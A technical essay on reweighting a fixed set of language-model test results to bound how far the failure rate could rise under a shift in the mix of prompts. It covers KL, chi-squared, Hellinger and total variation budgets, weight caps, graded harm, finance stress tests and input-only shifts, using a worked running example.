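# Bounding how far a model's failure rate could shift under distribution change, using reweighted evaluation data

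## Reweighting a fixed set of test results

Reweighting reuses recorded test results to estimate how a model would do on a different mix of inputs. A developer runs the model once on a fixed collection of inputs and records which outputs were wrong or harmful. The inputs, outputs and verdicts together form the evaluation set. When the inputs the model receives in practice later differ from the test inputs, an analyst gives some recorded results more weight and others less, so that the weighted evaluation set approximates the new mix.

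Suppose a language model failed on 20 of 10,000 test prompts, a failure rate of 0.2%. After release, users send a different mix of prompts, and the developer wants to know how high the failure rate could go. If the new prompts are available, it is probably best to test on them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this by having an unreleased model regenerate replies to past ChatGPT conversations. But next year's prompts do not exist yet, and judging outputs costs money, so it is useful to know how much an analyst can learn from the 10,000 existing results.

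The mix of conversations changes a lot over time. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Winter holidays account for some of the drop in coursework. Changes within a week can be larger. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) put personal use at around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions, among other things. Tax conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

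### Failures, mixes and weights

The failure indicator L is 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The test prompts came from the evaluation distribution P, and the failure rate p = E_P[L] is the average of L over P.

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure, and reweighting cannot correct a poor definition of L. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on 90 shared prompts, with 9,000 outputs per model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but 14.14% of its outputs were labeled non-refusals. Counting gibberish as a failure adds about six percentage points to GPT-OSS's rate and leaves Gemma's roughly unchanged.

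Now let Q be the shifted distribution, the mix after release, with failure rate q = E_Q[L]. The weight of a case is the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P, in symbols w = dQ/dP. A prompt that becomes five times as likely has weight 5. The whole method rests on one identity:

E_Q[L] = E_P[wL]

The left side of the equation is a sum over cases of each case's probability under Q times its L. Multiplying and dividing each term by the case's probability under P gives the right side, an average under P of w times L, which we can estimate from an evaluation set drawn from P. This step fails if Q includes cases that have zero probability under P, because it would divide by zero. Setting L = 1 everywhere shows that the weights must average 1 under P, so if some prompts count for more, others count for less.

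The table below shows an invented running example with 10,000 prompts of three kinds. The last three columns show what happens when medical prompts rise from 1% to 5% of the total and the other two kinds shrink in proportion.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share under P | Share under Q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 9,000 | 3 | 0.033% | 90% | 86.4% | 0.96 |
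| Coding | 900 | 5 | 0.56% | 9% | 8.6% | 0.96 |
| Medical | 100 | 12 | 12% | 1% | 5% | 5 |

Twelve of the failures now count five times each and the other eight count slightly less than once:

q = (12 × 5 + 8 × 0.96) / 10,000 = 67.7 / 10,000 ≈ 0.68%

The failure rate has more than tripled, although the model has not changed. Over a million prompts, the model would fail about 6,800 times, rather than the 2,000 times the test result would have suggested. A 5% share for medical prompts is plausible, since OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts healthcare at more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages.

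The identity is exact for averages over the full distribution, but an estimate from a finite sample depends on which cases were drawn. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows how it can fail, in a setup where the prompts stay fixed and the model changes. The experimenters sampled outputs from one version of a model and weighted each text by the ratio of its probability under the target version to its probability under the sampled version. In one setting, with 1,024 draws per case, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.33, but one of the 35 estimates was too low by a factor of 283. The sample for that estimate did not include a text that had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for the same target at a neighbouring setting.

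### Changed inputs and changed behaviour

The 0.68% figure applies the 12% failure rate of the old medical prompts to the new ones. This is valid under an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, where the inputs change but the model's chance of failing on each input stays the same. Let f(x) be the conditional failure rate, the chance of failing on input x. Under an input shift, p is the average of f over P, q is the average of f over Q, and the weight depends only on x. Reweighting assumes an input shift whenever an analyst uses an old result to stand for what the model would do on the same prompt next month.

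The method can't detect changes in f itself. Suppose the mix stays the same, but an update to the model raises the medical failure rate from 12% to 20%. The true overall rate is now 0.28%, but the reweighted estimate is still 0.2% because all the weights still equal 1.

Changing only the wording around a question can have this effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies systems that answer only when a score passes a threshold, which is chosen to keep the risk of error within a budget of 0.10. The researchers set the threshold using a default prompt template, then applied it to two others. The risk was 0.078 with a formal academic phrasing, but 0.203 with a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Setting the threshold again on examples with the reasoning template lowered the risk to 0.067. Even if the template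 counts as part of the input, making this an input shift, reweighting the default data would not help because they contain no prompts in the new template.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar distinction for automated judges. Even when the prompts are identical, a new model can write in a different style, which changes how the judge's scores relate to the true quality of the replies. Reweighting the prompts would not detect that change either.

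Whether a change counts as an input shift or a change in the conditional failure rate also depends on how finely the inputs are described. Suppose users start to send harder medical questions, but the model's chance of failing on each individual question stays the same. This is an input shift, but an analyst who records only the three categories of the running example will see the medical failure rate rise and treat it as a change in the conditional failure rate. The input-shift assumption is therefore more plausible when the prompts are described in more detail, though more detail leaves fewer test results in each cell.

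In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) have the user explicitly sort the variables into three groups: those whose distribution must stay fixed, those whose distribution may change given the fixed ones, and the rest, whose distribution given the other two groups stays the same. Letting the distribution of all the model's inputs change, with nothing fixed, gives the ordinary input shift. A hospital might prefer to test a narrower shift, in which doctors order laboratory tests more often while the patient population stays the same.

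It is hard to say how often real changes are pure input shifts. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, treat changes in user prompts as covariate shift and find a lot of it. They split WildChat, a public collection of a million user queries to OpenAI models, by date, user group and location, and compared the parts using MAUVE, a text similarity score where values near 0 mean a large shift. The average was 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places. They also report large losses in performance, but those losses come from head-to-head comparisons with models trained on the newer prompts. Such comparisons can help decide which data to train on, but they don't measure the change in one fixed model's failure rate.

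### Measuring the size of a shift

With no limit on the shift, the upper bound on the failure rate is useless. In the running example, the rate is 12% if every prompt is medical, but 100% if every prompt resembles one of the 20 that failed. The shift can be limited using a divergence, a number that measures how different Q is from P. The table lists four common divergences and a cap on the weights, with the value of each when medical prompts rise from 1% to 5% of the total.

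| Measure | Formula | Value for this change |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, D(Q‖P) | E_Q[log w] = E_P[w log w] | 0.041 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | E_P[(w − 1)²] | 0.162 |
| Total variation | E_P[max(w − 1, 0)] | 0.040 |
| Hellinger distance | √(½ E_P[(√w − 1)²]) | 0.089 |
| Weight cap | w ≤ Γ for every case | Γ = 5 |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the weight, averaged over the new mix. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Everything here uses D(Q‖P), which generally differs from D(P‖Q); for the same change, D(P‖Q) is 0.025.

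Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the weights under P. Because variance squares each weight's deviation from the mean, it is sensitive to a few large weights. In the example, the medical prompts are only 1% of the evaluation set but contribute 0.160 of the total divergence of 0.162.

Total variation has the plainest meaning, the share of probability that has to move from some cases to others. Here it is four points in a hundred. It runs from 0 to 1, as does Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and so dampens the effect of large weights. (Some authors leave out the factor of one half in Hellinger distance, or report its square, which is worth checking before comparing numbers from two papers.)

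The weight cap Γ limits how much more common any case may become. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that its logarithm is also a divergence, which they write D∞. A cap of 5 admits exactly those mixes that could be a subpopulation making up a fifth of the original mix. Readers with no feeling for nats may find the cap the easiest limit to argue about.

Numbers on different scales are not comparable. KL divergence and total variation are nearly equal in the table only because of the example chosen. If the medical share rose to 2% instead of 5%, total variation would be 0.010 and KL divergence would be 0.004.

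A divergence also doesn't depend on which prompts the model failed on. If 100 everyday prompts on which the model never failed go from 1% to 5% of the mix, every entry in the table stays the same, because the weights have the same sizes and apply to the same shares of the evaluation set. The failure rate, however, falls slightly, to 0.19%. Since the size of a shift doesn't determine how the failure rate changes, an evaluator has to consider the worst shift of a given size or say more about which shift is expected.

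### Three questions

The methods in this field answer three questions.

1. What is the worst rate for a given budget? Fix a shift budget ρ, the largest divergence the analysis allows, and find the highest E_Q[L] among all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. This is the worst-case failure rate, and each divergence has its own formula for it.
2. What is the smallest shift that produces a given rate? Fix a failure rate that would be unacceptable, say 1%, and find the smallest D(Q‖P) among all Q with E_Q[L] at or above it. This is the stability measure.
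3. What is the rate under a stated scenario? Fix a fact about the new mix, for instance that 5% of prompts will be medical, and estimate q under a Q that fits it.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that the objective of Question 1 is the constraint of Question 2, and vice versa. Which to ask depends on whether someone can supply a plausible size of shift or an intolerable level of performance. According to *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022), choosing a plausible size of shift is among the biggest obstacles to using worst-case measures, so the paper starts from an intolerable level of performance. Yu and colleagues agree that engineers can more easily name a tolerable error than a size of shift. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation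 Analysis*, also look for the smallest disturbance that causes a stated deterioration, and they count both corrupted data and changed proportions of subpopulations as disturbances.

This has some merit, but someone who learns that a shift of 0.04 nats would make a model unacceptable still has to judge whether 0.04 nats is a lot. They make that judgement after the calculation instead of before it, which is an improvement mainly when the answer is so extreme that nobody needs to argue over the exact figure.

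The scenario question needs an extra rule because a stated fact rarely determines Q. Many mixes are 5% medical, including some in which all the new medical prompts resemble the 12 that failed. The usual rule is to take the minimum-divergence projection, the distribution closest to P among those that satisfy the condition. The weights in the running example came from this rule. With KL divergence and no condition other than the 5%, the closest mix raises the weights of all medical prompts by one factor and lowers the weights of all others by another. This is a reasonable default, but the resulting estimate can be well below the worst case that fits the scenario.

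Yu and colleagues trace the worst-case question to operations research, where it is called distributionally robust optimisation, and the smallest-shift question to sensitivity analysis in statistics. Financial risk managers did much of the work on stated scenarios, for stress tests that reweight past market outcomes to fit an assumption about the future. Most of these methods were not designed for language models. Subbaswamy and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on models that diagnose sepsis from 17 recorded features of each patient. Prompts don't come with a set of recorded features, so someone has to decide which ones to use, such as topic, length or language, before the weights can depend on them.

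## The worst failure rate within a given amount of shift

When medical prompts rise from 1% to 5% of the mix in the running example, the KL divergence is 0.041 nats and the failure rate rises from 0.2% to 0.68%. The worst shift of the same size raises the failure rate to 2.5%. An analyst who can justify an assumed size for the shift, but doesn't know which shift will occur, should plan for a failure rate of 2.5%.

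To find this figure, we look for the weights that make the weighted failure rate as high as possible:

maximise E_P[wL] subject to w ≥ 0, E_P[w] = 1 and D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ

The first two constraints make Q a probability distribution, and the third keeps it within the shift budget. The calculation takes ρ as given and treats p as exact, although an estimate based on 20 failures in 10,000 has some sampling error. It also lets the weights depend on whether the model failed. If only the inputs can shift, fewer weightings are possible and the worst case is usually lower.

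### From 10,000 weights to one number

The problem has one unknown weight for each test result, 10,000 in the running example. Convex duality replaces them with one or two unknown numbers.

The method works for any f-divergence, meaning any divergence of the form E_P[f(w)] where f is convex and f(1) = 0. For KL divergence, f(t) = t log t − t + 1. The last two terms average to zero because the weights average 1. For chi-squared divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)².

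Put a price λ > 0 on each unit of divergence and a price η on each unit of weight. Any weights that meet the constraints satisfy

E_P[wL] ≤ E_P[wL] + λ(ρ − E_P[f(w)]) + η(1 − E_P[w])

because the λ term is at least zero and the η term is exactly zero. The right side is easier to maximise than the original problem, since no constraint now ties the cases together. For each case separately, we choose the w ≥ 0 that maximises w(L − η) − λf(w). The maximum is λf*((L − η)/λ), where f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. Mathematicians call f* the convex conjugate of f. Putting the pieces together gives

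worst-case failure rate ≤ λρ + η + λE_P[f*((L − η)/λ)]

for every λ > 0 and every η. Finding the λ and η that make the right side smallest is the dual problem. As long as ρ is above zero, the smallest value equals the worst-case failure rate exactly. This follows from a standard theorem of convex optimisation, which applies here because the unchanged mix, with all weights equal to 1, lies strictly inside the budget.

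For KL divergence, f*(s) = exp(s) − 1, and we can find the best η by hand. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)], and substituting this back leaves a search over λ alone:

worst-case failure rate = inf over λ > 0 of λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)] + λρ

In the running example with a budget of 0.05 nats, λ = 1 gives a bound of 5.3%, λ = 0.5 gives 3.1% and λ = 0.2 gives 6.2%. The minimum is 2.9%, at λ ≈ 0.37. These are all valid upper bounds, so a careless search for λ can only make the bound too high. The best λ is also the rate at which the worst-case failure rate rises with the budget, so another 0.01 nats would raise it by a little under 0.4 percentage points.

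The same derivation shows what the worst mix looks like. For KL divergence, the slope of f at w is log w. At the best weight for a case, the gain from a little more weight, L − η, equals its price, λ log w. Solving for w gives

w = exp((L − η)/λ) = exp(L/λ) / E_P[exp(L/λ)]

This is exponential tilting. The weight w grows exponentially with the loss L because the slope of KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of w. Cases with L above η gain weight, and those below η lose it. Chi-squared divergence has a slope of 2(w − 1), which is linear in w, so its worst-case weights increase linearly with L and are zero where the line would go negative.

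Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, solve this problem in general form for financial losses. They show that whenever a worst distribution exists, its weights are the derivative of f*, evaluated at a linear function of the loss. They call such weights a generalised exponential family, and the KL case gives the ordinary exponential tilt.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) uses these duals to train language models to do well under the worst shift in human preferences within a budget. Its KL version reweights the training examples, and its chi-squared version solves a one-dimensional dual problem. An evaluator has an easier job because the model stays fixed and a single search over λ is enough.

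### Closed forms for yes/no failures

When every output either fails or doesn't, even the search over λ is unnecessary, because there is always a worst case in which all failures share one weight and all successes share another. For any weights that meet the constraints, replacing each failure's weight with the failures' average and each success's weight with the successes' average doesn't change the total weight or the weighted failure rate. It also can't raise the divergence, because f is convex and averaging the inputs of a convex function never raises its average value (Jensen's inequality).

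If the failure rate goes from p to q, the two weights must be q/p for failures and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for successes. Each divergence is then a function of p and q, and we raise q until the divergence reaches the allowed limit.

- **KL divergence.** The divergence becomes kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The worst rate is the q above p at which this equals ρ. There is no simple formula for q, but a computer finds it instantly.
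- **Chi-squared divergence.** The variance of the weights is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting it equal to ρ gives q = p + √(ρp(1 − p)).
- **Hellinger distance.** The squared distance H² becomes 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q)). Writing p as sin²α and q as sin²β turns this into 1 − cos(β − α), so q = sin²(arcsin√p + arccos(1 − H²)).
- **Total variation.** Only the failures gain weight, and the probability they gain is q − p. With a budget of ε, q = p + ε.
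- **Weight cap.** The failures take the largest weight allowed, so q = min(1, Γp).

All of these worst-case failure rates reach a maximum of 100%, when all the probability is on the failures. In the running example, reaching 100% takes a KL divergence of ln 500 ≈ 6.2 nats or a weight cap of 500.

The table applies the formulas to the running example, with p = 0.2%. The third column uses round numbers for the amount of shift. The last column uses the size of the medical shift under each measure, so its entries are the highest failure rates that any shift of that size could produce.

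| Limit on the shift | Worst-case failure rate | With a round budget | With the size of the medical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | q with kl(q‖p) = ρ | 0.05 nats: 2.9% | 0.041 nats: 2.5% |
| Chi-squared divergence | p + √(ρp(1 − p)) | 0.1: 1.6% | 0.162: 2.0% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | sin²(arcsin√p + arccos(1 − H²)) | 0.0125: 4.1% | 0.0078: 2.9% |
| Total variation | p + ε | 0.05: 5.2% | 0.040: 4.2% |
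| Weight cap | min(1, Γp) | 2: 0.4% | 5: 1.0% |

The medical shift produces a failure rate of 0.68%, below every entry in the last column. The weight cap's entry is the closest because medical prompts include 12 of the 20 failures, and the shift already gives those 12 the maximum weight of 5. The worst case under the cap also gives the other eight failures a weight of 5.

The KL worst case at 0.05 nats is a much stranger mix. It gives each of the 20 failed prompts about 14 times its old weight and every successful prompt 0.97 times its old weight, whatever the topic. To produce this mix, users would have to start sending exactly the prompts the model gets wrong. This might happen if people were looking for the model's weak points, but ordinary changes in usage are unlikely to target failures so precisely.

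Even a small budget raises the bound a lot. For small ρ, the KL worst case is roughly p + √(2ρp(1 − p)), which rises most steeply near ρ = 0. A budget of 0.001 nats raises the worst-case failure rate from 0.2% to 0.43%, 0.01 nats raises it to 1.1%, and 0.5 nats raises it to about 15%.

### Why the divergences disagree about rare failures

The round budgets for KL, chi-squared and Hellinger in the table are the same size in one sense. When all the weights are close to 1, a Taylor expansion of each formula gives

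KL ≈ ½ E_P[(w − 1)²] and H² ≈ ⅛ E_P[(w − 1)²]

Chi-squared divergence equals E_P[(w − 1)²]. For mild shifts, a KL divergence of 0.05 nats corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 and a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0125. But the worst-case failure rate is 2.9% under the KL limit, 1.6% under the chi-squared limit and 4.1% under the Hellinger limit.

The next table repeats the calculation with the same three budgets and other starting failure rates.

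| Failure rate under P | Chi-squared 0.1 | KL 0.05 | Squared Hellinger 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.9% |
| 2% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.02% | 0.47% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

At a failure rate of 20%, the choice of divergence hardly matters. At 0.02%, the Hellinger bound is about six times the chi-squared bound.

The reason is that rare failures need large weights. Raising the failure rate from 20% to 33% takes a weight of about 1.7 on the failures, where the Taylor approximation is still reasonable, but raising it from 0.2% to 2.9% takes a weight of 14, where the approximation is useless. Halving chi-squared and multiplying squared Hellinger by four puts the divergences on a common scale. On that scale, a case with weight 1.1 adds 0.0050 to chi-squared, 0.0048 to KL and 0.0048 to Hellinger, while a case with weight 14.3 adds about 89, 25 and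 16. Large weights therefore add the most to chi-squared and the least to Hellinger, so for a given amount of shift, the worst-case failure rate is lowest under chi-squared and highest under Hellinger.

As p approaches zero, the chi-squared and KL bounds shrink to zero, though the KL bound does so very slowly. The Hellinger bound instead levels off at 1 − (1 − H²)², which is 2.5% for this budget, and the total variation bound levels off at 5%. Breuer and Csiszár give the condition behind this. If f(t)/t stays finite as t grows, a distribution at finite divergence from P can give positive probability to cases that have zero probability under P. Hellinger distance and total variation both meet this condition, so a small budget in either one includes shifts to kinds of prompts that the evaluation distribution could never produce. The 2.5% and 5% allow for all of those new prompts failing. Under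 KL or chi-squared, such a shift has infinite divergence, so no budget covers it.

(Breuer and Csiszár scale both chi-squared and squared Hellinger differently, so the budgets of 0.1 and 0.0125 used here would be 0.05 and 0.025 in their notation.)

Breuer and Csiszár know of no set of axioms that singles out one divergence for measuring risk. They report that in a related problem, inferring an unknown distribution from partial information, several sets of reasonable-looking axioms lead to relative entropy, which is another name for KL divergence. For measuring risk, the choice is mostly a judgement about how concentrated a shift could be. A developer who thinks that one rare kind of prompt could become 15 times as common has little reason to use chi-squared, which treats that kind of change as a very large shift. For a model with a failure rate well below 1%, it is probably best to calculate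 the bound under at least two divergences and see whether the decision depends on which one is used.

### Weight caps and the worst share of cases

Under the weight cap, no case can have a weight above Γ. Because the weights must also average 1, the worst mix gives weight Γ to the 1/Γ of cases with the highest loss and zero to the rest. The worst-case failure rate is then the average loss over those cases, which financial risk managers call conditional value at risk or expected shortfall.

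In the running example with Γ = 2, the worst half of the evaluation set has 5,000 results, including 20 failures, so the worst failure rate is 20/5,000 = 0.4%. With Γ = 1,000, the worst thousandth has 10 results, all failures, so the worst failure rate is 100%.

As Breuer and Csiszár note, expected shortfall fits the general framework if f(t) is zero for t between 0 and Γ and infinite above Γ. This f is a strange one, since it gives every permitted mix a divergence of zero, and the size of ρ stops mattering. The dual becomes

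worst-case loss = min over η of η + ΓE_P[max(L − η, 0)]

For yes/no failures, setting η = 0 gives Γp and setting η = 1 gives 1. The formula in the table is the smaller of the two.

In an earlier draft of their paper, circulated in January 2013, Breuer and Csiszár object to using expected shortfall for this purpose. The permitted distributions include P restricted to any set of cases that makes up a large enough share of it, and they consider some of these so different from P that an error in estimating P could hardly explain them. In the running example, a cap of 2 permits a mix that drops half of all prompts and doubles the weight of the other half. The KL divergence of this mix from the original is 0.69 nats, about 17 times that of the medical shift. The same cap forbids the medical shift, because medical prompts would need a weight of 5.

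This objection is weaker for usage data than for financial estimates, because a mix of prompts can change much more than estimation error would explain. A product launch could easily remove half the old traffic. But the example shows that a cap and a divergence budget limit different things. A KL budget lets the weights of a few cases grow a great deal, as long as the overall change stays small. An analyst can also impose both, which may be the most sensible option when failures are rare. With a budget of 0.05 nats and a cap of 5, the worst-case failure rate in the running example is 1.0%, because the failures reach the cap long before the shift uses up the KL budget.

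### When harm is graded

Suppose reviewers score each failure for severity instead of only recording that it happened. In the running example, let 16 of the 20 failures have severity 1, the other four severity 10, and all successes severity 0. The average severity per prompt is then 56/10,000 = 0.0056.

The primal and dual problems stay the same, except that L now stands for severity. The argument for two weights no longer works, because shifting weight from mild to severe failures raises the average severity without changing the failure rate. The answer now depends on the whole distribution of L.

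Under a KL budget of 0.05 nats, the worst average severity is 0.18, about 32 times the original. The exponential tilt gives the four severe failures a weight of 44 each and the 16 mild ones a weight of 1.4 each. The failure rate in this mix is 2.0%, below the 2.9% that the same budget allows when every failure counts equally. The worst mix depends on how harm is defined, so an analyst who cares about both the number of failures and their severity has to solve the problem twice.

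The chi-squared formula keeps its shape. The term p(1 − p) in the yes/no version is the variance of L, and with graded harm the worst average is

E_P[L] + √(ρ Var_P(L))

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and is exact as long as no resulting weight is negative. For a budget of 0.1, the worst average severity is 0.070, well under half the KL figure.

Under a total variation budget, the worst-case average severity depends heavily on the most severe case in the evaluation set. With a budget of 0.05, the worst mix moves 5% of the probability from harmless outputs to outputs of severity 10, which raises the average severity to 0.51. A single additional test result with severity 100 would raise that average to about 5. Total variation is therefore a poor choice for graded harm unless the severity scale has a natural maximum.

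With a weight cap of Γ = 2, the worst-case average severity is double the original average, because all the failures fall within the worst half of the results. With Γ = 500, the worst-case average covers only the 20 failures and equals 2.8. With Γ = 2,500, it covers only the four severe failures and equals 10.

### Stress tests in finance

Finance has dealt with graded losses for a long time. To estimate how much it could lose in a crisis, a bank traditionally picks a few scenarios, such as a fall in share prices combined with a rise in interest rates, and calculates its loss in each. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, find two faults in this practice. The people choosing the scenarios may leave out a dangerous one, or they may include some that are too implausible for anyone to act on. Breuer and Csiszár propose searching instead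 for the worst case among all the distributions within a relative-entropy ball around the estimated one. This is the same problem as above, because the ball is the set of distributions within a KL budget.

Each candidate in their search is a distribution of the risk factors, rather than a single outcome such as "share prices fall by 30%", as in a traditional scenario. They call these distributions mixed scenarios, and a changed mix of prompts is one too. They apply the method to several kinds of portfolio, and to default probabilities, correlations and macroeconomic stress tests.

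To calculate the worst case, they use the function Λ(θ) = log E_P[exp(θL)], where L is now the financial loss. The average loss under a tilt of strength θ is the derivative Λ′(θ), and the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from P is θΛ′(θ) − Λ(θ). The analyst increases θ from zero until the divergence reaches the budget. The average loss at that θ is the worst case, and θ equals 1/λ in the dual above.

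The equation has an exact solution when the loss is normally distributed. If the loss has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then Λ(θ) = μθ + ½σ²θ², the divergence is ½σ²θ², and the worst average loss is μ + σ√(2ρ). Suppose an invented portfolio has an expected gain of $2 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. A budget of ρ = 0.05 nats moves the average by 0.316 standard deviations, or about $3.2 million, which turns the expected gain into an expected loss of about $1.2 million. The worst distribution is still normal with the same spread, so it looks more plausible than the mix that multiplies every failed prompt by 14.

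Financial engineers have also worked on estimating these worst cases from samples. According to *Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation* (Ghosh and Lam, 2015), Glasserman and Xu (2014) measure the distance between a baseline model and its alternatives with a statistical divergence, and approximately solve the worst-case problem on simulated outcomes. An evaluator does something similar with a fixed set of test results.

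Ghosh and Lam treat a harder case, the performance of simulated systems such as queues. The duality argument works because E_Q[L] is linear in Q: it is the sum of each case's weight times its loss. In a queue, the waiting time depends on many arrivals, all drawn from the same uncertain distribution, so the expected waiting time involves products of weights and is no longer linear in Q. They solve this problem with an iterative algorithm that improves the distribution a little at each step. A similar difficulty would arise for a chatbot if failure depended on a combination of prompts within one conversation, with each prompt drawn from the shifted mix. An evaluator can avoid it by weighting whole conversations instead of individual prompts, provided that the evaluation set contains complete conversations.

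A systematic search stops people from overlooking bad scenarios inside the ball. It is less clear that it excludes implausible ones, because the only test of plausibility is a small divergence. Breuer and Csiszár accept that someone has to choose the radius by hand, as banks already do with the confidence level in expected shortfall.

### Losses with no upper limit

Some measures of harm, such as the money lost through a model's mistake or the number of people affected, have no natural maximum. For these, the KL worst case can be infinite however small the budget. Breuer and Csiszár prove in their January 2013 draft that this happens whenever the loss L is heavy-tailed, meaning that E_P[exp(θL)] is infinite for every θ > 0.

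Suppose, for example, that the probability of a loss above n dollars is 1/n², for n of 1 or more. The average loss is $2. Now move 0.18% of the probability to cases with losses above $1 million. These cases originally had a probability of one in a trillion, so their weights are enormous. But KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the weights, so it is only about 0.04 nats. The average loss is now above $1,800. Moving a slightly smaller share of the probability to losses above $1 billion gives about the same KL divergence and raises the average above $1 million. The average can rise without limit in this way, because the size of the loss grows much faster than the logarithm of its rarity.

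The trick fails if the probability of a loss above n falls exponentially, as e^(−n). The negative logarithm of that probability is then n, the same size as the loss, so going further into the tail gains nothing. In a borderline case, the worst-case average is finite but no distribution reaches it, so an analyst gets a valid bound but has no worst-case distribution to examine.

Other divergences have different conditions for a finite worst case. For chi-squared, Breuer and Csiszár show that the worst case is finite if the square of the loss has a finite average. The example above narrowly fails this condition too. For Hellinger distance, the worst case is infinite whenever the loss is unbounded, however thin its tail. A weight cap has the weakest condition, because the worst case is at most Γ times the original average.

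The problem doesn't arise for failure rates, because L is never above 1. E_P[exp(L/λ)] is therefore at most exp(1/λ), and the failure rate can't exceed 100% under any mix. The problem also doesn't arise for a severity scale with a fixed maximum.

When the measure of harm is unbounded, the calculation will look fine even if the true worst case is infinite, because any evaluation set has a largest recorded loss and so the formulas always return a finite number. One warning sign is a bound that keeps jumping upwards as new test results come in. An analyst who sees this could put a ceiling on the loss and state it next to the bound, or switch to a weight cap.

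## Allowing only the inputs to shift

The worst-case failure rate of 2.9% for a KL budget of 0.05 nats is too pessimistic for most purposes. A language model's outputs are partly random, and users control which prompts they send but not how the random sampling turns out. The model might have only a 10% chance of failing on one of the 20 prompts it failed in the test. If users send that prompt 14 times as often, as in the worst mix, the model will still fail on it only about one time in ten, but the calculation counts every repetition as a failure.

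### Replacing outcomes with conditional failure rates

Under an input shift, the weight can depend on the input x but not on whether the model failed. Cases with the same x then share one weight, and the average of L over those cases is the conditional failure rate f(x). This gives

E_P[w(X)L] = E_P[w(X)f(X)]

so the worst-case problem is the same as before, with f in place of L. For a KL budget, the dual becomes

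worst-case failure rate = inf over λ > 0 of λ log E_P[exp(f(X)/λ)] + λρ

The new bound can't be higher than the old one, because it is the maximum failure rate over a subset of the weightings used for the old one. Any weighting that depends only on x and meets the constraints is also permitted in the unrestricted problem, where it gives the same failure rate.

In the dual, the average of exp(L/λ) for a given x is 1 − f(x) + f(x)exp(1/λ). Because exp is convex, this is at least exp(f(x)/λ), with equality only when f(x) is 0 or 1. Restricting the shift to inputs therefore lowers the bound when failures are partly random, and makes no difference if the model always fails on some inputs and never on the rest.

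Suppose we describe each prompt in the running example only by its category. The next table shows the worst input shift for a budget of 0.05 nats.

| Kind of prompt | Conditional failure rate | Share under P | Weight | Share in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.033% | 90% | 0.95 | 85.3% |
| Coding | 0.56% | 9% | 1.02 | 9.2% |
| Medical | 12% | 1% | 5.5 | 5.5% |

The overall failure rate in this mix is 0.74%, about a quarter of the unrestricted 2.9%. The mix is also easy to imagine, since it is mostly a rise in medical prompts. The earlier change to 5% medical prompts gives a failure rate of 0.68%, which is within 0.01 percentage points of the highest rate that any input shift of the same size could produce.

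The bound falls for the other ways of limiting the shift too.

| Limit on the shift | Any case can shift | Only the three categories can shift |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, 0.05 nats | 2.9% | 0.74% |
| Chi-squared divergence, 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.58% |
| Squared Hellinger distance, 0.0125 | 4.1% | 0.86% |
| Total variation, 0.05 | 5.2% | 0.80% |
| Weight cap, 2 | 0.4% | 0.37% |
| Weight cap, 5 | 1.0% | 0.87% |

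The choice of divergence matters less when only the inputs can shift. The KL, chi-squared and Hellinger bounds now run from 0.58% to 0.86%, down from 1.6% to 4.1%. Medical prompts are five times as common as failures, so the worst mix needs weights of about 5 instead of 14, and the divergences differ most at large weights. The bounds from the weight caps change little because the caps already kept the weights on the failures low.

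### How finely to describe the inputs

The 0.74% figure assumes that prompts within each category keep their old proportions. Suppose 20 of the 100 medical prompts are hard questions on which the model fails half the time, and it fails on 2.5% of the other 80. The medical failure rate is still 12%. But if hard questions can become more common independently of the other medical prompts, the worst case at 0.05 nats rises from 0.74% to 1.5%.

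Allowing only the inputs to shift rules out some weightings, so it never raises the bound. A finer description of the inputs permits more weightings, so the bound either rises or stays the same. The finest description treats every prompt as its own category. If the model always fails on 20 of the prompts and never on the others, the bound is then back at 2.9%, even though only the inputs shift.

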